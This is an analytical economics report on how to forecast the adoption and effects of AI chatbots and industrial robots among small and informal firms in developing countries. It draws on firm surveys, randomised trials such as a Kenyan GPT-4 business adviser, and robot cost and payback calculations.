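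The survey's methods leave some room for error. In India, interviewers telephoned businesses that had taken part in an earlier, much longer survey, according to World Bank (2026) documentation. They reached 1,355 of 10,479 in March and April 2026. Statisticians adjusted the weights to keep the sample representative, but weights cannot fully correct for owners who agreed to a second interview because they were interested in AI. The survey in India also leaves out farming, banking, health and education.

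### Surveys of unusual firms

Other surveys report much higher use in developing countries because they cover unusual firms. In June 2025, the World Bank's IFC surveyed over 2,200 companies in more than 85 countries, all of which had received investment from the IFC or from funds in its portfolio. The World Bank's *How AI travels* reports that about 40 percent of them used AI. The rate was 64 percent among companies that described their industry as mainly technology and 16 percent among the others, so about half of the sample must have been technology companies, a far larger share than in any developing economy. The 16 percent rate is a better guide to ordinary businesses, though even the companies outside technology had attracted professional investors.

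The survey is more useful for comparing firms of different ages. Of the companies founded before 2000, 10 percent used AI, compared with more than half of those founded after 2015. Part of that difference is because the newer companies are more likely to be technology companies. Still, as with electric motors in Japan, a forecast that follows only existing firms could miss much of the growth in AI use.

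Surveys of small firms in rich countries can also be unrepresentative. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports a survey of over 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 OECD countries and states that the sample is not representative. Of these firms, 61 percent used AI, but 76 percent of the users were "AI novices" who relied on simple tools for isolated tasks, according to Entnerd's *OECD Study*. The second figure is probably more reliable, since firms that volunteer for a survey about digital tools are unlikely to understate their skill.

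The International Monetary Fund has reported that nearly 60 percent of Indian firms use some form of AI, according to ETV Bharat. India is also one of the six countries where the World Bank found that an average of 20 percent of firms use chatbots. If 60 percent of Indian firms used chatbots, the other five countries would have to average only 12 percent. The IMF's definition of AI may be broader, but a forecaster should find out which firms the figure covers before using it.

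### Use by individuals

Data on individuals cover people whom firm surveys miss, including the self-employed. In the World Bank's April 2025 figures, about 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT. The share was 5.8 percent in the upper-middle-income group, 4.7 percent in the lower-middle-income group and only 0.7 percent in the low-income group. The gaps are wider as a share of the whole population, because fewer people in poor countries are online.

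These estimates come from website traffic, so one person with a phone and a laptop can count twice, which inflates the figures, especially in rich countries. The data also miss much of China's traffic, which lowers the upper-middle-income figure. They cover only one chatbot, as of a year and a half ago, so they are better for ranking groups of countries than for estimating today's level of use.

The World Bank uses the same data to separate exposure from adoption. An internet user in a high-income country is 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, but exposure to AI is only 3 times as high. A forecast that multiplies the high-income adoption rate by low-income countries' relative exposure would therefore overestimate their current use by a factor of about 12.

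Even rich countries differ more in how much workers use AI than in how many use it. In early 2026, 43 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 36 percent in Britain and 26 percent in Italy. But the share of working hours spent using it was about twice as high in the United States as in Britain, and more than three times as high as in Italy. The gap in adoption is also growing. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the American share rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the shares in Germany, France and Italy rose by about 1 point or less.

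### The missing informal firms

The World Bank's AI survey leaves out informal firms, and national statistics often do too. In the Dominican Republic, 35 percent of formal companies with internet access use AI, according to Dominican Today's *One in three formal businesses in the Dominican Republic already integrates AI* (2026).

There is very little evidence on informal firms' use of AI, and none of the firm surveys described here provides a rate for them. The World Bank does survey informal businesses, and its *Data Updates* (2026) lists new data from cities in Sri Lanka, Yemen, Afghanistan and Laos since September. Its AI surveys, which now also cover Malaysia and Türkiye, are separate and return to firms from its main surveys of formal businesses. Adding a few questions about AI to the informal surveys would be a cheap way to start filling the gap, though those surveys usually cover selected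 cities rather than whole countries.

Until someone collects such data, forecasters have to use indirect evidence. Nigeria's paper-based firms keep records much as informal ones do, but they are registered and have at least five workers, so their 21 percent rate of AI use is probably too high for a typical informal business. Data on individual use give a lower figure. In April 2025, 4.7 percent of internet users in lower-middle-income countries used ChatGPT. If each person in a two-person shop had the same chance of using it, about 9 percent of such shops would have had a user. The share using it for work was probably lower, because many shopkeepers are offline and some users never ask about work. That share may have grown since, and counting other chatbots would raise it.

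The choice of which firms to survey matters because informal and very small businesses employ so many people. Suppose the firms in a survey employ a fifth of a country's workers, and a quarter of those workers are in firms that use a chatbot. That quarter makes up 5 percent of the whole workforce. If 2 percent of the remaining workers are in businesses that use one, the national figure is about 7 percent, but if 15 percent are, it is 17 percent. Surveying additional formal firms would barely narrow that range, while even a small survey of informal businesses could narrow it considerably.

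## Estimating what small and informal firms gain from AI tools

Forecasting incomes requires an estimate of how much firms gain from AI, as well as how many use it. Comparing users with non-users gives a poor estimate because better-managed firms are more likely to use AI and would probably have earned more even without it. Researchers avoid this problem by offering a tool or training to randomly chosen firms and comparing them with the rest. Only a few such trials with small firms have reported results, and the gains are very uneven.

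### An AI adviser for Kenyan business owners

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) built a business adviser on OpenAI's GPT-4 and let Kenyan business owners consult it over WhatsApp. They recruited 640 owners through Facebook advertisements. The businesses, which included fast-food stalls, poultry farms and cybercafes, made an average profit of about 120 dollars a month. The researchers gave 322 randomly chosen owners free use of the adviser and regular reminders to use it. They gave the other 318 a written business guide, which almost nobody used.

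An owner might ask how to win back customers from a competitor, and the adviser would reply with three to five suggestions. The owner could type a suggestion's number to learn more. The researchers had instructed the adviser to tailor its suggestions to small Kenyan firms, so an owner who needed capital would hear about informal savings groups instead of venture capital. The average owner received nearly 24 suggestions.

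The researchers asked about revenue and profits in four surveys over the next two months and found no detectable average effect. The adviser may still have made a difference, because the estimates were imprecise. In the 2024 version, one estimate of the average effect was 0.05 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). Given how much earnings varied in the comparison group, this is a gain of roughly 6 percent, with an interval from a 7 percent loss to a 20 percent gain. When the researchers capped more of the extreme values, the estimate fell to −0.01.

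The researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose initial performance was above the median with those below it. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser lowered the weaker half's performance by nearly 10 percent and may have raised the stronger half's by over 15 percent. The evidence for the loss is stronger. Results in the online appendix by Otis and colleagues imply that if the adviser had no effect, a gain this large would appear about 7 times in 100, and a loss this large less than once in 100.

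### Why the weaker owners lost money

The weaker and stronger halves of the owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. A computer model used to classify owners as weaker or stronger from their messages was right only 49 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

The owners differed in what they did next. Among weaker owners, 39 percent of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. A discount that attracts no new customers lowers revenue. Stronger owners made changes that were more specific to their business. One found other sources of power for blackouts, and another started renting out gaming accessories at a cybercafe.

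This explanation is less certain than the result, because the researchers looked for it only after seeing who had gained and lost. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues blamed the losses on weaker owners asking for help with harder tasks, but in later versions they blamed those owners' choice of advice.

Other explanations are possible. "Weaker" here means lower revenue and profits, which can result from a bad location or a lack of cash as well as from poor judgement. An owner with no savings can cut prices but can't buy a generator. Two months may also be too short to judge advertising, which costs money before it brings in customers. Part of what owners lost through discounts went to their customers, so the fall in revenue overstates the loss to the local economy.

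### Teaching firms where to use AI

The Kenyan owners had to work out for themselves what to do with the adviser. Two later trials tested whether training or examples help.

According to the World Bank, a programme in Czechia that combined training, learning from other firms and trying out AI tools raised AI adoption by 26 percent. Participants also made new business contacts and grew faster. The programme appears to be the trial registered as *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* (Pereira-Lopez, 2025), in which 307 small and medium-sized firms expressed interest and 168 entered the draw. The researchers invited 112 of them to workshops on tools such as ChatGPT and the design program Canva Pro, and the other 56 got nothing during the study.

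The trial is small for measuring a 26 percent increase. If half of the uninvited firms used AI anyway, that increase would be 13 percentage points, but a simple comparison of 112 firms with 56 would have a margin of error of about 16 points. The researchers may have got a more precise estimate by using what they knew about each firm beforehand. They registered the trial two months after the workshops ended, so the registration is weak evidence that they chose their measures in advance.

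The other trial took place among 515 fast-growing start-ups. *Mapping AI into Production*, by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning (who also worked on the Kenyan trial), tested whether firms fail to gain from AI because they don't know where to use it. All the start-ups got access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended general workshops on entrepreneurship.

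The start-ups that saw the cases found 44 percent more uses for AI than the comparison group, completed 12 percent more tasks and were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They did not want more workers, and their demand for outside investment was 39.5 percent lower.

The 44 percent figure is a rise in the number of uses each firm found for the tools. The World Bank calls this adoption, but every start-up already had the tools, so the figure is closer to a measure of depth of use. The 1.9 figure is an average, and the gains were largest at the 90th percentile of revenue and above. For example, if 100 start-ups each earn 1,000 dollars and the cases help ten of them earn 10,000, average revenue rises to 1.9 times its earlier level even though the other 90 gain nothing. One start-up in the trial went from no revenue to 40,000 dollars in ten weeks,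 and a few like it can raise the average a lot.

Just telling firms that their competitors invest in AI seems to have a small effect. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a trial within a December 2025 survey of euro-area firms. About 80 percent of firms underestimated how many similar firms used AI, by 18 percentage points on average. Learning about competitors' past investments in AI led firms to raise their own planned investment by nearly 2 percent. This trial measured plans and the other measured revenue, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that an awareness campaign alone would do little.

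### Farmers and online sellers

The most encouraging result for very small businesses comes from farming. The World Bank reports that in a 2025 randomised evaluation, Ama Krushi, a phone advice service in the Indian state of Odisha, improved farming practices, increased harvests and reduced severe crop losses. The benefits were 9 to 15 times the costs, partly because phone advice can cost as little as 15 cents per farmer per year. But the service began in 2018 and added AI later, so the result is better evidence for cheap phone advice than for generative AI.

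Larger claims for AI in farming often come from comparisons without random assignment. Farmers in seven African countries who used an AI service called Virtual Agronomist had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who didn't. The World Bank warns that farmers who sign up may already be better managers or have more fertiliser and equipment. These figures are therefore not comparable with the results of randomised trials.

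Small firms can also gain from AI that someone else runs for them. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes randomised trials on an online retail platform with hundreds of thousands of sellers, most of them small businesses. The platform's engineers added AI to several stages of the sales process, so sellers did not have to work out where to use it. The study reports sizeable gains in the targeted stages, equivalent to about 6 percent of the *growth* in revenue per user in global e-commerce over the period. If revenue per user grew by 10 percent, the gains would equal an increase of only 0.6 percent.

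### Does AI help the least skilled most?

Economists disagree about who gains most from AI. Some argue that it replaces scarce expertise, so people with the least expertise should benefit most. Their best-known evidence is a study of customer-support workers by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in which an AI assistant that suggested replies raised output by 15 percent. Less-skilled workers gained more than skilled ones, according to *Generative AI at work*, a set of teaching notes with the same title as the study. Otis and colleagues point out that experiments with writing and consulting tasks also found that weaker performers gained most. If small businesses were similar, a shopkeeper who could never afford an accountant would gain more than a factory that employs three accountants.

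Others argue that running a business depends on judging which advice to follow, so AI benefits people who already have that judgement. A support worker who gets a suggested reply only has to decide whether it answers the customer. A Kenyan business owner had about 24 suggestions, on topics from pricing to staff, and might not learn for weeks whether one had worked.

| Study | Who used the AI | What they had to decide | Who gained most |
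|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Employees | Whether to use a suggested reply | Less-skilled workers |
| Kenyan adviser | Owners | What to ask, and which advice to follow | Owners already doing well |
| Start-ups | Founders | Where in the firm to use AI | A small group with very high revenue |

The start-up trial is weaker evidence than it seems that AI favours stronger owners, because the firms that gained most were those that ended up with the most revenue, and they were not necessarily the strongest at the start. The main evidence is therefore the Kenyan trial, which the study of customer-support workers doesn't contradict. According to the teaching notes, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that AI advice may have a different value where products or conditions change quickly, and cite the Kenyan result.

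Both sides could be right about different tools if the benefit depends on how much a tool leaves the user to decide. Watanabe and Uchihira (2025), in *Business Model Design Support System Using Generative AI*, tested a tool that guides small firms through designing a business model, using set prompts and a database of examples. It was especially useful to beginners, while experts could manage with an ordinary chatbot. The experiment did not measure profits. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026), which studied a planning tool at a small business centre, reports that owners can get a chatbot to write a business plan but have trouble turning its generic text into one that describes their own customers and operations.

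The results for employees with set tasks are the better guide to gains from a tool that tells a farmer which week to sow, but the Kenyan results are better for a general chatbot that advises on the whole business. Forecasts for the chatbot should also allow for losses. These choices of evidence are provisional until a trial compares the profits of similar owners using each kind of tool.

### From a trial result to a forecast

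The figures below adapt the Kenyan results to a made-up country where only a quarter of the small firms using a chatbot for advice resemble the stronger half of the Kenyan sample. The first two rows come from the trial, and the last two are assumptions.

| | Weaker firms | Stronger firms |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of being offered the adviser | −10% | +15% |
| Share of those offered it who used it | 88% | 84% |
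| Effect on those who used it | −11% | +18% |
| Share of firms using a chatbot | 75% | 25% |
| Share of those firms' sales | 40% | 60% |

The trial compared all owners who were offered the adviser, including those who never messaged it, with those who weren't. Dividing the effect of the offer by the share who used the adviser gives the effect on users, assuming the adviser made no difference to non-users. An adoption rate counts only users, so it should be multiplied by this larger effect.

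Weighting the two groups by their share of users gives an average loss of about 4 percent of sales, because three-quarters of the firms that use the chatbot are in the weaker group. In the Kenyan sample, which is split evenly between the groups, the same calculation gives an average gain of about 3 percent. The average changes from a loss to a gain when about 39 percent of users resemble the stronger half.

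The total sales of firms using the chatbot rise by about 6 percent, even though most of these firms lose, because the stronger firms are larger. If firms using a chatbot account for 10 percent of all small firms' sales, small firms' total sales rise by 0.6 percent. A forecast of output should use the 6 percent figure, but the share of firms that gain is the right figure for forecasting how many owners will be better off.

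The range around that figure is wide. In the 2024 version, the confidence interval for the stronger half runs from a loss of about 2 percent to a gain of about 30 percent. Moving only that estimate from the bottom of the interval to the top changes the total from a fall of about 0.6 percent to a rise of about 1.7 percent.

A trial can also supply the gain per worker, $g$, in the threshold calculation. A 15 percent gain is worth about 215 dollars a year to an owner who works alone and makes the average profit in the Kenyan sample, which is more than the 100 dollars the calculation assumes for a subscription. If following the advice loses the owner money, the tool isn't worth using even if it is free.

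### Volunteers, lost sales and old models

Firms that join trials are seldom typical. The Kenyan owners had responded to an advertisement and completed three surveys before they received anything. Their average age was 26, and 36 percent already used ChatGPT at least once a week. Just over half had finished college, whereas college graduates ran only 7 percent of the informal firms in the surveys that La Porta and Shleifer studied. Otis and colleagues compare the two groups by age, schooling and sector but not by registration status, so their comparison provides no separate estimate for informal firms.

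As with surveys, reweighting the results can correct only part of this problem. Existing ChatGPT users create an error in the other direction. Some owners in the comparison group probably asked ChatGPT for advice during the trial, so the results may understate the difference between using AI and not using it.

A firm's extra sales may also come at the expense of its neighbours. If one cafe on a street gains 15 percent by advertising, and all of its new customers used to eat next door, the street has gained nothing. Otis and colleagues checked that such effects did not distort their comparison, but their 640 firms were scattered across Kenya, so any customers they took would mostly have come from businesses outside the trial. If half of the extra sales came from other small firms, the 0.6 percent in the earlier example would fall to 0.3 percent.

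The changes firms made give some indication of how large this error is. Discounts and advertisements mostly move customers between sellers, while a cafe that stays open during a blackout may serve people who would otherwise have bought nothing. A better test would offer the tool to many firms in some towns and none in others, then compare the towns' total sales. If sales rise at the firms with the tool but not across their towns, those firms took sales from others nearby.

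Models also change faster than researchers can publish. The Kenyan trial ran from May to November 2023 and used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The AI adviser had only the information that owners typed in. A current system that can read a shop's sales records could show an owner that the last discount lost money, which might prevent much of the harm to weaker owners. But if those owners did worse because they lacked cash, better advice would help them less.

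The firms in the start-up trial probably used much better models than the Kenyan owners did, because a registration that seems to describe the trial, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim and Kim, 2025), gives a start date of September 2025. The gains were still concentrated in a few firms, but start-ups usually have very unequal revenue, so this may reflect the kind of firm more than the technology. The Kenyan loss of 10 percent is best treated as a pessimistic case for today's tools, and a forecast should also include a case in which weaker owners neither gain nor lose. In the example, changing only that assumption would raise the gain in total sales from 0.6 to about 1.1 percent.

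## Forecasting robots separately from software

The trials with small firms tested tools and advice that reach an owner through a phone or a computer. Their results don't apply to robots, which have high upfront costs. Someone has to mount a robot arm, fit it with a gripper or a welding torch, make it safe to stand near and program it. When it breaks down, a technician has to come to the workshop. A robot also needs long runs of similar products, because each new shape can mean new tooling and more programming. A carpenter who makes a different table for every customer might spend longer setting up a robot than it saves.

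*How to grow manufacturing and create jobs in a digital economy* (Banga and te Velde, 2018) lists obstacles that Kenyan manufacturers face in adopting digital technology, including costly capital, scarce credit, a shortage of skills, and expensive, unreliable electricity. All of these are bigger obstacles to adopting robots than to adopting chatbots. For example, a trader with a charged phone can keep using a chatbot during a power cut that stops a production line.

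Robots also compete with local wages. A robot costs roughly the same in Nairobi as in Chicago, but the pay it replaces does not.

### Payback at two wage levels

The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values the world's yearly robot installations at 16.7 billion dollars. The federation's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reports that factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024. If the 16.7 billion dollars covers those robots, the average robot costs about 31,000 dollars.

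Fitting and programming add to the price of the arm. The example below assumes they cost twice as much as the arm, which brings the total to 93,000 dollars. An older estimate suggests this total is about right. According to BusinessTech, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) put the full cost of a spot-welding robot at 133,000 dollars in 2014 and expected it to fall by another 22 percent by 2025, which would make it about 104,000 dollars.

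Suppose the robot replaces two workers, one on each of two shifts, and costs 3,000 dollars a year to run. The wages are those of the two made-up economies in the threshold calculation.

| | Wage of $40,000 | Wage of $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving after running costs | $77,000 | $3,000 |
| Payback time, arm only | 5 months | 10 years |
| Payback time, arm and fitting | 14 months | 31 years |
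| Workers it must replace to break even | 0.5 | 6 |

The last row spreads the 93,000 dollars over ten years at 10 percent interest. With running costs, the robot costs about 18,100 dollars a year.

In the threshold calculation, a firm paid the fixed cost once, so a large enough firm could always spread it thinly. With robots, most of the cost recurs with each one. A factory with 60 welders who each earn 3,000 dollars a year would need 30 robots to replace them and would lose money on every robot, so this robot is unprofitable in the low-wage economy at any firm size.

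Firm size matters more where wages are high, because a firm there needs enough repetitive work to keep the robot busy. The work has to fill about half of one worker's time, and even a tiny specialist firm may have that much. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) page includes a photograph of a two-person family welding business that uses a robot arm.

With these assumptions, the robot breaks even at a wage of about 9,100 dollars. Robohub's *Takeoff in robotics will power the next productivity surge in manufacturing* cites a BCG estimate that manufacturers start to invest seriously when a robot is 15 percent cheaper than a worker. That margin raises the required wage to about 10,700 dollars. Expensive credit raises it much further. At 40 percent interest, a robot in the low-wage economy would have to replace 14 workers instead of 6.

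A robot that did the work of four people would break even at half the wage needed for an equally priced robot that did the work of two, so a forecaster should calculate the break-even wage separately for each task. This calculation leaves out precision, which is another reason some factories buy robots. Precision may be why carmakers install them in countries where wages are low.

### Who has the robots

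Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, up 9 percent from 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 59 percent of them in China. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* gives the federation's figures for robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers.

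| Country | Installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 | Robots per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 452 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| Mexico | under 5,200 | −7% | 64 |

The world average is 152, and African countries are far below it. In 2015 they bought about 0.2 percent of the robots sold worldwide, though they produced around 3 percent of world output, according to ODI (2018), a London think tank.

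Robot density depends as much on the count of workers as on the count of robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third in the world. RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* reports that by April 2026 China was 22nd, with 166 robots per 10,000 workers, after the federation adopted new Chinese employment data. China had around 2 million robots, so the new figure implies about 120 million manufacturing workers. With the same number of robots, China would rank above Germany only if it had fewer than half as many workers. The world average has the same problem, since the federation calls 152 a new peak but gave 162 in its 2024 release. Forecasters should therefore track the number of robots, and calculate density only with a workforce count that stays the same from year to year.

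Within countries, large firms are the most likely to buy robots. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021), in *Robots and Firms*, followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and found that firms that adopted robots had been performing better beforehand. Larger plants, exporters and plants with more low-skilled labour were more likely to adopt. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* reports similar results for Germany. In the American survey that Hubmer and Restrepo cite, robots were also more common in the largest firms.

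Small firms that buy robots seem to gain the most from them. Carles Méndez studied nearly 5,000 Spanish manufacturers over the same years and found that productivity rose more in smaller firms, according to AlphaGalileo's *The use of robots increases productivity in SMEs*. But small firms that buy robots are unusual. They probably had more repetitive work or better managers than other small firms, so an ordinary workshop should expect smaller gains.

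### Italy, Mexico and India

Italy is evidence against the idea that small firms hold robots back. Its firms are small by rich-country standards, yet it installed about 7,800 robots in 2025, second in Europe only to Germany. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Imprese* reports that 28 percent of Italian firms in a survey by the Politecnico di Milano, a technical university, used robotics.

However, that survey can't cover ordinary Italian workshops. It puts total robotics spending at 3.5 billion euros and the average user's spending at 456,000 euros a year, which implies about 7,700 users. If those are 28 percent of all firms, the total is about 27,000, a tiny fraction of the businesses in Italy. Even the "small" firms in the survey spend an average of 160,000 euros a year on robotics. Italy is also outside the top ten countries for robot density, so it has fewer robots per 10,000 workers than the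 eighth-ranked United States, which has 323. Italy is good evidence that a country of smallish firms can support a large robot market, but it gives little reason to think that its smallest firms take part.

Mexico fits the claim less well. By Tybout's figures, most of its manufacturing workers were in plants with 50 or more people, as in the United States, yet Mexico has only a fifth as many robots per worker. Lower wages could explain the difference, as the payback calculation suggests, and so could a different mix of industries.

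India has many tiny plants, but it installed almost 10,500 robots in 2025, the sixth-highest number in the world, and installations have grown by 27 percent a year since 2020. India is big enough to have many large factories even if most of its workers are elsewhere, so installations could keep growing for years without reaching small workshops.

These cases suggest that a robot forecast should start with a country's wages and industries, then use firm size to predict which firms will buy robots.

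### Ageing and automation

Wages rise when workers become scarce, so countries with ageing populations should automate sooner. *Aging Economies and AI Adoption* (Nguyen, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, tests this with World Bank surveys of 89,380 firms in 144 countries between 2022 and 2025. The surveys include firms' descriptions of recent improvements to how they work. Nguyen used a language model to sort these descriptions and found 1,656 firms, or 1.9 percent, that described adopting automation, robots or AI. Only 221 mentioned AI explicitly, so the results are mostly about machines.

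The rate is low partly because it counts only recent changes that an owner chose to describe, so a factory that installed robots in 2015 would not appear. The differences between groups of firms are more useful than the overall rate. Nguyen's breakdown implies that about 0.9 percent of firms with fewer than 20 workers had automated something, compared with 3.5 percent of those with 100 or more. In South Asia, only 18 of 11,607 firms had done so.

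Nguyen measures ageing by the number of people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age. When that number is ten higher, a firm is about 0.6 percentage points more likely to automate, after adjusting for income, internet use, firm size and other factors. The effect is 1.6 points among firms with 100 or more workers and 0.3 points among those with fewer than 20.

Richer and better-run countries might have both older populations and more robots. Nguyen therefore predicted each country's current age structure from the size of its age groups in 2000, which recent technology could not have influenced. The estimate rose to 0.9 points, based on the coefficient in the paper's table, although the text gives 0.09. This method doesn't rule out that countries with large middle-aged generations in 2000 already differed in ways that favour automation.

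A more serious limit is that the effect shrinks to 0.3 points and is no longer statistically significant when Nguyen weights the firms to represent each country's formal businesses. This happens because the weights give small firms more influence. The surveys also leave out informal firms and those with fewer than five workers. A forecaster can reasonably expect ageing to speed up automation in large factories in Thailand or Brazil, but the study gives little reason to expect it in small workshops there.

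### The Kenyan furniture forecast

In a 2018 ODI brief, Karishma Banga and Dirk Willem te Velde forecast when robots would become cheaper than workers in furniture making. They expected this to happen in 2023 in the United States and in 2034 in Kenya. They expected robots in the United States to become cheaper than Kenyan workers in 2033, which would give American companies a reason to bring production home. Business Daily's *Digital skills to shape Africa industry* gives a date between 2038 and 2042 for Ethiopia.

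The forecast depends on two trends that Banga described to the broadcaster VOA: the cost of robots was falling by around 6 percent a year, and wages in developing countries were rising. *Using digital technology to become globally competitive* makes clear that the Kenyan wage is for formal workers. Robots would take longer to undercut workers in informal workshops, who usually earn less.

A 6 percent annual fall in robot prices looks optimistic. BCG's figures for spot-welding robots imply that their full cost fell by 3.4 percent a year from 2005 to 2014, and BCG expected declines of only 2.2 percent a year after that. The price of robot arms may have fallen faster than that of complete systems. If the average price fell by 6 percent a year to reach 31,000 dollars in 2024, it must have been about 45,000 dollars in 2018. Even then, a shift towards smaller robots could have lowered the average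 without any model getting cheaper.

A slower decline in robot costs would delay the crossover considerably. If Kenyan wages grow by 3 percent a year and robot costs fall by 6 percent, a crossover in 2034 implies that robots cost about 4.3 times as much as workers in 2018. From the same starting point, if robot costs fall by only 3 percent a year, the crossover comes in about 2042. Forecasters who publish a single year for such an event should also give the years for slower and faster declines.

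The first forecast date, 2023, has passed. American factories of all kinds installed almost 38,500 robots in 2025, the third-highest number on record, so there was no obvious break after 2023, but furniture is too small a part of that total for this to refute the forecast. A crossover is also only the point at which costs are equal. Under BCG's 15 percent rule, Kenyan factories would start to invest about two years later, and only if they made enough identical furniture to keep a robot busy.

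The date varies by industry too. In American car plants, a robot welder already cost about 8 dollars an hour in the mid-2010s, compared with 25 for a worker. A Kenyan car plant might therefore automate well before a Kenyan furniture factory, and a national average would not show either date.

### Cheaper arms and cheaper fitting

China is the most likely source of cheaper robots. Chinese manufacturers sold 195,000 robots at home in 2025, 15 percent more than in 2024. Their share of the home market fell from 57 to 55 percent, so they are not yet driving foreign brands out. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a five-year plan that puts robotics at the centre of Chinese industry. Domestic sales figures don't show what a workshop in Kenya would pay for a robot arm, and the purchase price is only part of the cost.

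The robot can replace two workers earning 3,000 dollars a year. The table shows how many it would have to replace at different prices.

| Change | Cost of arm and fitting | Workers it must replace |
|---|---|---|
| None | $93,000 | 6.0 |
| Arm at half price | $77,500 | 5.2 |
| No fitting cost | $31,000 | 2.7 |
| Both | $15,500 | 1.8 |

Halving the price of the arm barely helps, because fitting makes up two-thirds of the total. AI could matter most by reducing the fitting cost, since a robot that learned a task from a demonstration and coped with parts in slightly different positions would need far less programming and tooling. The International Federation of Robotics says that easier programming and integration are already making robots cheaper to install and bringing in new groups of customers. In the low-wage example, however, the robot pays for itself only if the arm becomes much cheaper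 and the fitting cost almost disappears.

### Renting by the hour or by output

Renting helps firms that can't keep a robot busy. At two shifts a day, the robot in the example costs its owner about 4.50 dollars an hour. Suppose a workshop in the high-wage economy pays about 10,000 dollars a year in wages for two hours of welding a day. Buying a robot would cost more than that, at 18,100 dollars a year, but renting one at cost for those hours would cost about 2,300. Even if transport and waiting added 40 percent, as they did for Ugandan carpenters, renting would be much cheaper than paying the welder.

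Where workers earn 3,000 dollars a year, an hour of labour costs about 1.50 dollars, a third of what a robot's owner would have to charge to break even. Renting therefore solves the problem of small scale but not of low wages. Renting spread woodworking machines in Uganda because they were already worth using at local wages. Charging by output, such as a price per weld, moves the risk of idle time from the workshop to the supplier, but the supplier still has to recover the cost of the robot.

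Robots are also harder to share than planers, because a robot arm has to be installed and programmed again each time it moves to another workshop. A service centre where several workshops bring their parts is therefore more plausible than a robot that moves between them. It would work best where many firms make nearly the same thing.

### General-purpose robots

Robots that could switch between jobs without refitting would change these calculations the most, and many companies are trying to build them in human form. The robots now common in factories and warehouses are much more specialised. According to the International Federation of Robotics, suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24 percent more than in 2024, adding to the 5 million industrial robots already in use. Of the service robots, 117,000 were for transport and logistics.

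The federation's press photographs show humanoids on some car assembly lines. But humanoids still need to match human dexterity and productivity to fill gaps in the workforce, according to The Robot Report's account of the federation's views. Euronews' *Cinque milioni di robot lavorano nelle fabbriche mentre frena l'hype sugli umanoidi* (2026) describes the excitement about humanoids as slowing.

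Firms' plans for AI-equipped robots are ahead of their current use. Among Italian firms that expect to invest in robotics in 2026, 29 percent intend to buy robots that combine AI, sensors and continuous learning. The federation expects installations of industrial robots to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7 percent a year, which is slower than in 2025. An industry association has little reason to underestimate growth in its own market, so this is a sensible central forecast for the next three years. It is better to model general-purpose robots as a separate scenario than as a small upward adjustment to the trend, with explicit assumptions about their price, working speed and installation cost.

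National totals would be slow to show a change among small workshops, because one car factory can buy more robots than a thousand carpenters. These signs would appear sooner:

- Suppliers quote a price for a working robot, including fitting, that is close to the price of the arm.
- Service centres with robots open among workshops that make similar products, and their customers come back.
- In repeated surveys, automation grows faster among firms with fewer than 20 workers than among those with 100 or more.
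- Workshops keep using their robots after a subsidy or a free trial ends.

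## Tracing effects on workers and on firms that do not adopt

A country whose firms automate slowly can still lose jobs to automation. Its few large employers may automate, leaving some of their staff to look for informal work. Foreign companies may also automate work they used to buy from the country, such as answering phones or assembling goods. A forecaster who has estimated who will use AI in Bolivia or Kenya still has to estimate the effects on the workers and firms that don't use it.

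### When large employers at home automate

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a typical Latin American economy in which half of all work is informal. In the model, formal firms use machinery, labour and imported AI to make goods for international markets. Informal firms use only labour and sell to local households. Workers move freely between the two kinds of firm, so both pay the same wage.

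The results depend mainly on the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and formal workers, which measures how readily firms swap one for the other when their relative price changes. If the price of AI halves relative to wages, a firm with an elasticity of 1.5 uses about 2.8 times as much AI per worker and spends 41 percent more on AI per dollar of wages. With an elasticity of 0.8, it uses about 1.7 times as much AI per worker but spends 13 percent less on AI per dollar of wages. Economists call AI and labour substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

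Cheaper AI reduces formal hiring because firms hand some tasks to AI and need fewer people for the same output. It also increases formal hiring because firms' costs fall, so they produce and invest more, which takes more people. Montes-Rojas and colleagues simulated a 1 percent fall in the international price of AI and added up the deviations from normal over the next 20 quarters.

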